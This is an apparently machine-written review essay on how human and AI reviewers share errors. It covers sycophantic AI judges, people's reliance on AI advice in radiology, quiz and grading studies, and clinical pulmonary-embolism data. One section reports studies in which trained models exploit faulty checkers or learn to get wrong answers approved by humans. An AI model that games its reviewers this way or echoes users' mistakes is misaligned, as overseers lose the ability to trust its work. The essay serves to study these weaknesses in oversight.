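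According to the same paper, people who rate answers in a hurry tend to approve flawed ones that are assertive, flattering or long, and a model that learns to predict their ratings will probably favour those answers too. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) lists biases that researchers have found in AI judges, including preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position, and for the judge's own output. The last of these probably does not come from human annotators. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which appeals to authority and attractive presentation swayed both human and AI judges. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, the same comparison found that people and AI judges differed in how well they noticed misinformation.

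AI judges also make errors that people don't. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AIs mark essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Three were language models, and two were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and no explanation. Where the criteria used a scale, the AIs agreed with each other more than with the human labels. When one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

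On six of the seven sets of texts with scaled criteria, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, since the AIs read the researchers' version of the criteria and the human raters read each benchmark's original instructions. A person paired with one of these AIs might still benefit, because an AI that marks more harshly is less likely to approve a text that the person wrongly approved. Adding another AI to the pair would help much less.

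### What survives training for approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Outputs get low ratings when raters notice a flaw, but those with flaws the raters miss are rated about as highly as good ones. Training therefore removes the errors that people notice and has little effect on the ones they miss.

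Suppose that 90% of an agent's plans are good, 8% have an obvious flaw and 2% have a hidden one. Reviewers approve 95% of the good plans, 5% of those with an obvious flaw and 90% of those with a hidden flaw. Real training is more complicated, but suppose that after one round the agent produces each kind of plan in proportion to how often reviewers approved it. The table also includes an AI reviewer that learned from the same people's verdicts. It approves each kind of plan at the same rate as they do, but judges each plan separately.

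| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 90% | 97.5% |
| Plans with an obvious flaw | 8% | 0.5% |
| Plans with a hidden flaw | 2% | 2.1% |
| Share of bad plans the human approves | 22% | 75% |
| Share of bad plans both reviewers approve | 16% | 66% |

After the training, the agent makes only a quarter as many bad plans, but most of those left are ones that neither reviewer can catch. A company that measured its reviewers' false approvals before the training would badly underestimate them afterwards. Phi, the correlation between the two reviewers' errors on bad plans, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it falls from 0.67 to 0.57 while their joint false approvals quadruple.

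Under this rule, a kind of plan becomes more common if reviewers approve it more often than the average plan. Plans with hidden flaws therefore become slightly more common at first, when the average approval rate is 88%, and slowly decline once that rate passes 90%. If reviewers preferred some flawed plans to good ones, perhaps because leaving out a safety check makes a plan look simpler, those flawed plans would eventually replace the good ones.

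Experiments with automated checkers produced this outcome. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started with a model that already exploited a faulty checker in 56% of its responses. After the model was trained on the checker's verdicts, the share of its responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluating model answered questions about each solution, and its answers served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model in training had learned to get wrong solutions approved. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

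Wen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with human reviewers. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and 45 people judged outputs from before and after the training. People approved more of the outputs after the training, although correctness barely changed. In all three versions of the experiment, the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by roughly 20 percentage points. People spent no less time on the outputs from the trained models.

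The errors that remained were harder to spot. After training, the arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, and the evidence the models made up was more convincing. The wrong programs had fewer of the slips that people look for first, were harder to read, and often passed every test that people wrote for them. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

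The size of the effect is in doubt. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The critics reran one version of the experiment with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where the software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

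The original figures therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary RLHF. They are more relevant to pipelines where reviewers can't see enough to judge the work, such as one where a person and an AI both approve plans based on a summary. Training an agent on those approvals would reward it for good summaries, whether or not the plans were good.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt a view that the user has stated. It can make an AI agree with its human reviewer even if the AI would have judged the item differently on its own.

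Suppose an AI sees the human's verdict first. With probability e it repeats that verdict, and otherwise it judges for itself, approving 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones with errors independent of the human's. For plans the human has approved,

likelihood ratio of agreement = (e + (1 − e) × 0.95) / (e + (1 − e) × 0.20)

If the AI always echoes the human, e is 1 and the ratio is 1/1, so its approval doesn't change the odds. For the human reviewer in the earlier examples, who approves 855 good plans and 20 bad ones, the ratio and the residual risk change with e as follows.

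| How often the AI echoes the human | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Residual risk after both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.75 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.4% |
| Always | 1 | 2.3% |

Echoing makes the AI's rejections rarer but no less informative. When it judges for itself, it rejects 80% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. Echoing reduces both rates in the same proportion, so each rejection still divides the odds that the plan is good by 16.

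How often models echo a user's mistake depends heavily on the question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models a question, then had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer three times. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, 6.4% of those about puzzles where a single clue ruled it out, and 29.7% of those about puzzles where ruling it out took several clues.

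On the harder puzzles, the models gave in to the user 35.5% of the time when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle, compared with 3.5% when they could. That is bad for review, because people most need a second opinion on items that are hard to check. In the table above, an echo rate of 30% more than halves the likelihood ratio. But when Yang and colleagues set two of the models to maximum reasoning, neither adopted a wrong answer in any conversation about a reasoning problem.

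The user's apparent expertise also matters. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, had seven models diagnose 1,035 written cases, then told them that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Every model became less accurate when told that clinicians favoured it, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. In a check on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, accuracy was 71.8% with neighbours and 64.9% with clinicians. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted most towards a wrong answer when it came from a specialist in the field. An AI is therefore likely to be a less independent check on a senior expert if it knows that the expert has already approved the item.

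In those experiments, the models gave their own answers before they were shown the other view. Lopez and colleagues instead compared models' answers to cases with and without a clinician's reasoning included. They used 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models, and told the models to do their own analysis. With the clinician's reasoning, a model's list of possible diagnoses shared at least three with the clinician's list in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8% without it. Much of that agreement was useful, because the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. When the researchers instead used a misleading list that omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

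The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps, and the models repeated many of them, including 32% of those that could have caused a death. Repeating each run 20 times and keeping only steps that appeared in more than half the runs cut that share to 5%. Telling some of the models that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy lost to the misleading notes.

An earlier verdict can influence an AI judge even if nobody argues for it. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave AI judges an earlier evaluation of each item as background information. On industry data with human labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. In a separate test of numerical scores, telling the judge to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its overall effect. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine leading models as judges on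 difficult, borderline items. When scripted objections changed a judge's verdict, they usually moved it away from the truth.

However, models do not echo right and wrong views equally. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients told models what condition they thought they had, and all but one of the models adopted a correct belief more often than any incorrect one. Agreement from such a model is therefore still some evidence that the human is right. For a reviewer like the one in the table, though, echoing the human's approval of good plans changes little, because the AI would have approved 95% of them anyway. Nearly all the damage comes from bad plans that the AI approves but would have rejected if it had not seen the human's approval.

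### Whether better models make more human mistakes

Whether more capable models make more human-like mistakes seems to depend on the task. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenes, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, and their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many common human mistakes. On Richardson and colleagues' logic problems, by contrast, models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard were no more accurate, but more of their errors were the human fallacies that the researchers' theory predicts. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and the researchers had chosen only problems on which their theory predicts a fallacy.

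The evidence from vision is mixed. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the errors of 45 models with those of ten people on 80 silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Thirty of those made errors that matched people's less closely than people's errors matched each other's. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched people about as closely as people matched each other. Across all 45 models, however, greater accuracy went with slightly more human-like errors (a rank correlation of 0.38), contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

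Capability doesn't reliably protect against sycophancy either. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), larger models were worse than smaller ones at resisting misleading legal authorities. More reasoning helped in Yang and colleagues' puzzles. In Lopez and colleagues' cases, it made GPT-5 less vulnerable to misleading clinicians but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

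These comparisons cover everyday scenes, logic, silhouettes, law and medicine. None of them tests whether models' errors in approving an agent's plans or reviewing code become more human-like as the models improve. Even if they do, a better model makes fewer errors that a human reviewer could share, as long as the bad plans stay the same. But if developers keep training the agent on its reviewers' approvals, its remaining bad plans will increasingly be ones the reviewers miss.

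## How people use an AI's agreement in experiments

People often count the same information twice, even when an experimenter has told them exactly how their sources overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, imprecise estimate. One group of 47 participants saw all four estimates. Another 47 saw A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. These participants knew about the averaging and could recover the other three estimates by doubling each report and subtracting A's estimate.

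Suppose A's estimate is 200 and the other three are each 100. The participant sees 200, 150, 150 and 150, which average 162.5. The best answer is 125, the average of the four original estimates. Someone who answers 162.5 has given A's estimate a weight of five-eighths instead of a quarter.

Enke and Zimmermann scored participants from 0 (fully accounted for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group. In the example, a score of 0.68 means an answer of about 150. When higher stakes nearly doubled average earnings, the median was still 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0.00. Most participants had the skills to get the answer right, and drawing their attention to the overlap changed their beliefs considerably. The main difficulty seems to be noticing the problem, and this is harder for a reviewer working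 with an AI because nobody has described the overlap to them.

In a similar experiment, Hossain and Okui (*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, 2019) found almost complete correlation neglect, meaning that participants treated correlated signals almost as if they were independent. Participants also gave too little weight to information from other people relative to their own private information. So the same person can undervalue a source and still double-count the information they share with it.

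### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found both mistakes among professionals doing something close to their normal work. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital, estimate the probability of various conditions, and decide whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. In a two-by-two design, the researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, which had no access to the histories.

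Most of the radiologists read different patients under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them. For these last two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and reduced it when the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also reduced accuracy when the radiologist had been confident that the condition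 was absent.

Extra information can't, on average, hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been using it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

log(final odds) = d × log(radiologist's own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

For someone who updates correctly, b and d are both 1. If b is below d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight. A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The ratio should measure what the AI's prediction adds to what the radiologist has already seen, but a radiologist who treats the two as independent uses the ratio the prediction would have on its own. The researchers estimated both versions from the same radiologists' readings with and without the AI. In the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI as independent, with b at 0.26 and d at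 0.88.

Underweighting the AI wastes information but does no harm by itself. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 40%, would recommend follow-up above 50%, and should move to 60% after seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologist gives the AI a quarter of its proper weight, the estimate rises only to 45%. The decision is still wrong, but it was wrong before. If the estimate should have risen to 90%, it rises to 56%, and the decision changes for the better. A radiologist who underweights the AI always moves in the right direction and never too far, so any change of decision is one the full evidence supports. (Strictly, this requires d to be exactly 1. Overweighting the AI can also do harm, but these radiologists did the opposite.)

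Treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction is evidence for the condition, because it is twice the base rate. But suppose the radiologist has looked at the same X-ray and already thinks the chance is 50%. If the condition were present, the AI would probably have given more than 30% on an X-ray that looks that suspicious, so its prediction should lower the radiologist's estimate slightly. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent, and gives it the weight estimated in the experiment, instead moves up to 56%. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average when they should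 have fallen.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI as independent. The average error, measured as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer (0 or 1), was about 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change if radiologists had used the AI correctly |
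|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. Correct use would have reduced the average error by nearly 0.08, or about a third.

Because radiologists use the AI's predictions so badly, the researchers calculate that it is usually best for the AI to decide the cases where it is confident and for radiologists to decide the rest without seeing its prediction. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help. Under the recommended policy, most cases get only one opinion,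 so there are seldom two that could agree.

"Correct" in this study means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-rays and the histories. A condition counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%, so a condition that radiologists tend to miss would count as absent. The choice of panel also affects how good the AI looks. When the researchers used the other participants' readings as the standard, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those readings included the clinical history. Showing the AI's predictions produced a similar pattern of gains and losses under the alternative standards the researchers tried.

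### When an AI backs a wrong answer

The radiologists saw probabilities, so their study had no clear moment of agreement, but a study of quiz teams did. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. On the bonus questions, a team first chose an answer without help. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

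The teams' first answer was right 42.6% of the time and their final answer 81.4% of the time. They would have scored 77.5% by picking the right AI whenever at least one of them was right. By the paper's main count, teams kept a wrong answer in 3.7% of the cases where an AI could have corrected them, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.5%.

Teams did much worse when one AI repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer. Gor and colleagues report that teams then failed to switch 60.7% of the time, although the figure in the introduction is 57.6%. A chart in the appendix shows 72% of 25 cases, after correcting for its percentages all being 100 times too large. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 86%. Even 52% is far above the rates in the same chart when neither AI backed the team. Teams then kept a wrong answer in about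 5% of 284 cases where the AIs disagreed with each other, and in 1% of 200 cases where the AIs agreed.

The researchers call this confirmation bias, but sticking with an answer that one AI has backed is often sensible. The chart shows 184 cases in which exactly one AI backed a team's correct answer, compared with the 25 in which one AI backed a wrong answer and the other could have corrected it. Teams couldn't use the pattern of votes to tell which situation they were in. The study also didn't assign agreement at random. When people and an AI give the same wrong answer to a question, that answer is probably unusually tempting and would be hard to give up even without the AI's support.

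### Whether agreement makes people too confident

An AI's agreement should make a person somewhat more confident. In Shi and colleagues' data, the unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of all items and on 69% of those where Sonnet agreed with them, counting every item that both got wrong as an agreement. If the committees' and Sonnet's errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 76%. A committee that assumed independence would therefore be about seven points too confident when Sonnet agreed.

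An experiment on judging ages found that people hardly reacted when an AI agreed with them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces each and asked for the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then recommended either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, and participants' first answers were right 62% of the time.

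| First estimate that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change towards the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | Over 21 (agrees) | Under 1 point |
| At least 90% | Under 21 (disagrees) | 20 points |
| At most 10% | Over 21 (disagrees) | 29 points |
| Just below 50% | Over 21 (disagrees) | 8 points |

Kovach and colleagues estimate that once participants put the chance at 62% or higher, hearing "More likely Over 21" no longer raised their estimates on average. The pattern was therefore not limited to people already at 90%, who had little room to move up. The AI gave this recommendation for 83% of those over 21 and 30% of those under, so if its errors were independent of the participant's, an estimate of 70% should rise to about 87%. Staying at 70% is correct only if the AI adds nothing to what the participant has seen. The half of participants who received the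 AI's accuracy figures updated in much the same way as the rest.

This result is hard to reconcile with the radiology model. Kovach and colleagues fitted a model of the same type to their own data, and two alternatives predicted people's answers better. In one, people move only if their belief conflicts with the recommendation. Someone who is 70% sure that a person is over 21 already agrees with the recommendation "more likely over 21", so they don't move. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference, since a radiologist who thinks 70% and sees an AI's 90% has a number to move towards. A verdict of "approve" in a review pipeline is more like the age recommendation. On this evidence, a confident reviewer won't become much more confident when the AI also approves. But the reviewer does miss a disagreement that might have made them reconsider, since disagreement moved even very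 confident participants by 20 points or more.

An AI can also inflate a person's confidence by supplying evidence that fits what the person already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows that even a perfect reasoner becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth if the examples are chosen to fit the reasoner's current hypothesis. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who received unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often. The equivalent in a review would be an AI that agrees with the reviewer that a plan is safe and then lists only the reasons why it is safe.

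### What a reviewer can see without copying the AI's mistakes

An AI's work can be useful to a reviewer even when its verdict is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of that work to show reviewers. Their raters checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence score. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

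The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. Only the version with search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. Raters who saw this version were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI got right, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. They were right on 64.0% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

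Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters where it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. Raters who saw a verdict alone were less accurate where the AI was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters who saw two opposing arguments from the AI, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did about as well as unassisted raters, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong.

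The correlation between errors would be a misleading way to compare these versions. By the published figures, the correlation (phi) between individual raters' errors and the AI's on these sentences was about 0.10 without help and 0.17 with the search results and quotations. It rose because the quotations helped raters most on sentences the AI got right, but raters still caught at least as many of the AI's mistakes as they did without help.

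Raters who saw search results and quotations probably avoided over-reliance because this evidence was often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong only if its final verdict was wrong, and didn't check the earlier steps. If the AI had failed to find the one source that settled the question, the rater would have had the same incomplete evidence.

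The experiment also tested help only on sentences where the AI was unsure. The combined system kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences. The published accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that no human checked. The combined system was still right on 91.3% of sentences, better than the AI alone.

The benefit of the quotations disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, raters without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult ones, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. A company that tested a display on new reviewers could therefore be wrong about its effect a few months later.

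### When the AI's verdict comes first

Believing that a verdict came from an AI can affect whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some participants that another person had given the mark and others that an AI had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. When the mark was too generous, teachers corrected it at similar rates whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. When it was too harsh, they were less likely to correct it if they thought it came from an AI, and the gap between their revised marks and fair ones was 22% wider. Megalokonomou attributes this to people interpreting strictness in an AI as competence.

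Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. In a review pipeline, a harsh mark corresponds to a false rejection and a generous one to a false approval, so the experiment found extra deference to AI for false rejections, the less dangerous mistake. But it compared an AI's mark with a person's, and a wrong mark from either could have influenced the teachers, so it doesn't show how many of the generous marks they would have avoided by grading the work from scratch.

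Professional training may not help much. DHInsights reports experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors were no better than lay people at noticing an AI's classification errors, even when they saw evidence that a treatment had no effect.

### Too much reliance or too little

Some of these experiments found that people rely on AI too much, and others that they rely on it too little. The findings conflict partly because of what researchers count. Under-reliance can appear only on items the AI gets right and over-reliance only on items it gets wrong, so the same display can produce both. Jain and colleagues' raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still rejected 14% of its correct verdicts, and also followed it into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, but still often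 moved their assessments in the wrong direction because they overlooked what they had in common with it.

It probably also matters whether people answer before seeing another answer. The quiz teams and the people judging ages committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and mostly erred towards keeping their own. The teachers started from a mark someone else had supplied. But order can't explain everything, because many of the radiologists saw the AI's prediction alongside the X-ray from the start and still gave it too little weight.

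For a pipeline that relies on joint approval, one of the two kinds of error is more serious than the other. In the plan-approval example, each reviewer approves 20 of the 100 bad plans, and their errors are independent. Suppose the human sees the AI's verdict and sometimes adopts it when the two disagree, equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

| How often the human gives way | Bad plans the human approves | Bad plans both approve | Residual risk after both approve |
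|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 25% of disagreements | 20 | 8 | 1.0% |
| 50% of disagreements | 20 | 12 | 1.4% |
| Always | 20 | 20 | 2.3% |

The human's accuracy is the same in every row, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect from the AI. But when the human defers to the AI in a quarter of their disagreements, the number of bad plans that both approve doubles. Similarly, in Shi and colleagues' assisted conditions, accuracy barely changed but people caught far fewer of the model's errors.

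Deferring to the AI more wisely would make the human more accurate, but it wouldn't bring the joint false approvals below 4. When the human drops a mistaken approval because the AI rejected the plan, the joint count stays the same, since the AI's rejection had already ruled out a joint approval. When the human defers to a mistaken approval, the count goes up. In such a pipeline, deferring helps mainly because fewer good plans are held up. To lower the joint count, the human has to reject some bad plans that both would otherwise have approved. The AI's approval gives the human no reason to do that, but a quotation or a log entry might. With blind review, an organisation can at least tell which of its agreements came from two separate judgements.

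## Evidence from review systems in daily use

A hospital has its readers' verdicts and its patients' later outcomes, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the items and know the right answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how often radiologists and an AI agreed in ordinary work at a large academic health system. The data cover 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. The health system introduced the AI at its eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022.

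Doctors had ordered every scan because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs and kills more than 30% of untreated patients. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious region marked. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results. The study has AI predictions for 53,880 scans.

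| 53,880 scans | AI flags a clot | AI flags no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reports a clot | 8.9% (about 4,810) | 1.6% (about 850) |
| Radiologist reports no clot | 1.7% (about 940) | 87.8% (about 47,290) |

The two agreed on 96.7% of scans. But clots are uncommon, so two readers who reported them at random, at the same rates as these two, would still agree on 81%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results, and take the gap as a sign that radiologists accept the negative results more readily. The same gap could arise between readers who never see each other's verdicts. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and two independent readers each find 92% of the clots and wrongly report a clot in 1% of the patients without one. Each would agree with 84% of the other's flags and 98% of the other's negative results.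 The study's rates are also 84% and 98% if every scan is weighted equally, rather than every radiologist.

These imaginary readers would both miss only about 34 clots in 53,880 scans. The real number could be far higher, because every agreement rate in the study would be the same even if 500 of the 47,290 patients whom both readers cleared had a clot.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They overruled 2–3% of negative results throughout.

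Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may have started deferring to the AI without checking as carefully. Or the AI may have raised fewer false alarms. The invented figures below show how each explanation could produce the same fall, with very different results for patients.

| Per 1,000 flags | Real clots flagged, year one → year two | Rejected in year one | Rejected in year two | False alarms among accepted flags, year two |
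|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists learn | 880 → 880 | 195 real clots, 105 false alarms | 15 real clots, 105 false alarms | 1.7% |
| Radiologists defer | 700 → 700 | 15 real clots, 285 false alarms | 6 real clots, 114 false alarms | 21% |
| The AI improves | 700 → 894 | 15 real clots, 285 false alarms | 19 real clots, 101 false alarms | 0.6% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues discuss learning and deference as explanations, and also suggest that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. They do not choose between these explanations. The platform's interface improved during the study, but they describe its core functionality as consistent, which counts against the explanation that the AI got better.

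The number of diagnoses is weak evidence the other way. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so if radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 flags because they were learning or deferring, they should have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans. If the AI had merely stopped raising false alarms, diagnoses would have stayed level. The monthly share of scans with a diagnosed clot showed no discernible change, but it varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a two-point rise.

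Individual radiologists' records are also inconclusive. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags in a year to rejecting none. That could reflect deference, but it could also be chance, because the typical radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which means about seven flags a year. Someone who rejects 12% of flags would reject none out of seven about 40% of the time. Among the radiologists who disagreed most, the rejection rate fell from around 65% to 30% by the second year and was back at about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists deferred too much at first and then recovered their independence, but with so few flags per person, chance could also explain some of the change.

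The same agreement rate can also come from different behaviour. Radiologists who rarely looked at the AI's preview image, for about 8% of alerts, accepted 81% of its flags, as did those who looked most often, for about 45% of alerts. The first group may have been ignoring the AI and the second scrutinising it. Those who looked at the preview for about 26% of alerts had the highest acceptance rate, 91%.

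A record of each radiologist's opinion before the alert would help most. Agarwal and colleagues had something similar in their chest X-ray experiment, because some of their radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI. The hospital data contain only the radiologist's final signed report.

### What the follow-up scans can show

Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that when the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan, the two never disagreed in the same way on the second. Their percentages imply that there were 26 such patients. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist both reported a clot in 8 of them, and neither did in 17. The 8 may have had clots that the radiologist missed on the first scan, or clots that formed later.

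In another 48 patients, only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan. On the second scan, neither reader found a clot in 26 of these patients. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have worked in the meantime. Neither group is large enough to show whether the flags that radiologists rejected in the first year were correct more often than those they rejected later. That comparison would distinguish learning from deference.

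The second scans may also show clots that both readers missed the first time. The published percentages imply that about 1,080 patients whom both readers had cleared were scanned again within 30 days, and that at least one reader then reported a clot in about 140 of them. Some of those clots will have been new, and some of the reports will have been false alarms. Doctors presumably rescanned the patients who worried them, so the proportion can't be applied to the 96.5% of cleared patients who did not return in that time.

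Death rates are no better a guide. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call mortality roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year stayed at about 12%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI to 5.1% afterwards. That rise may simply reflect sicker patients, since the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

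Breast screening offers better evidence because doctors later find some of the cancers that readers miss. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a screening that did not find it, and before the next screening or within about two years. If a radiologist and an AI both cleared the mammogram, they may both have missed the cancer.

An interval cancer, one found between screenings, may have been missed at the last screening, but it may also have been invisible then or not there at all. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 interval cancers. They classed 17% as clear misses, found nothing visible in 41%, and saw faint signs in the rest. A Swiss review of 119 cases, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found no abnormality in 69%, even in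 retrospect.

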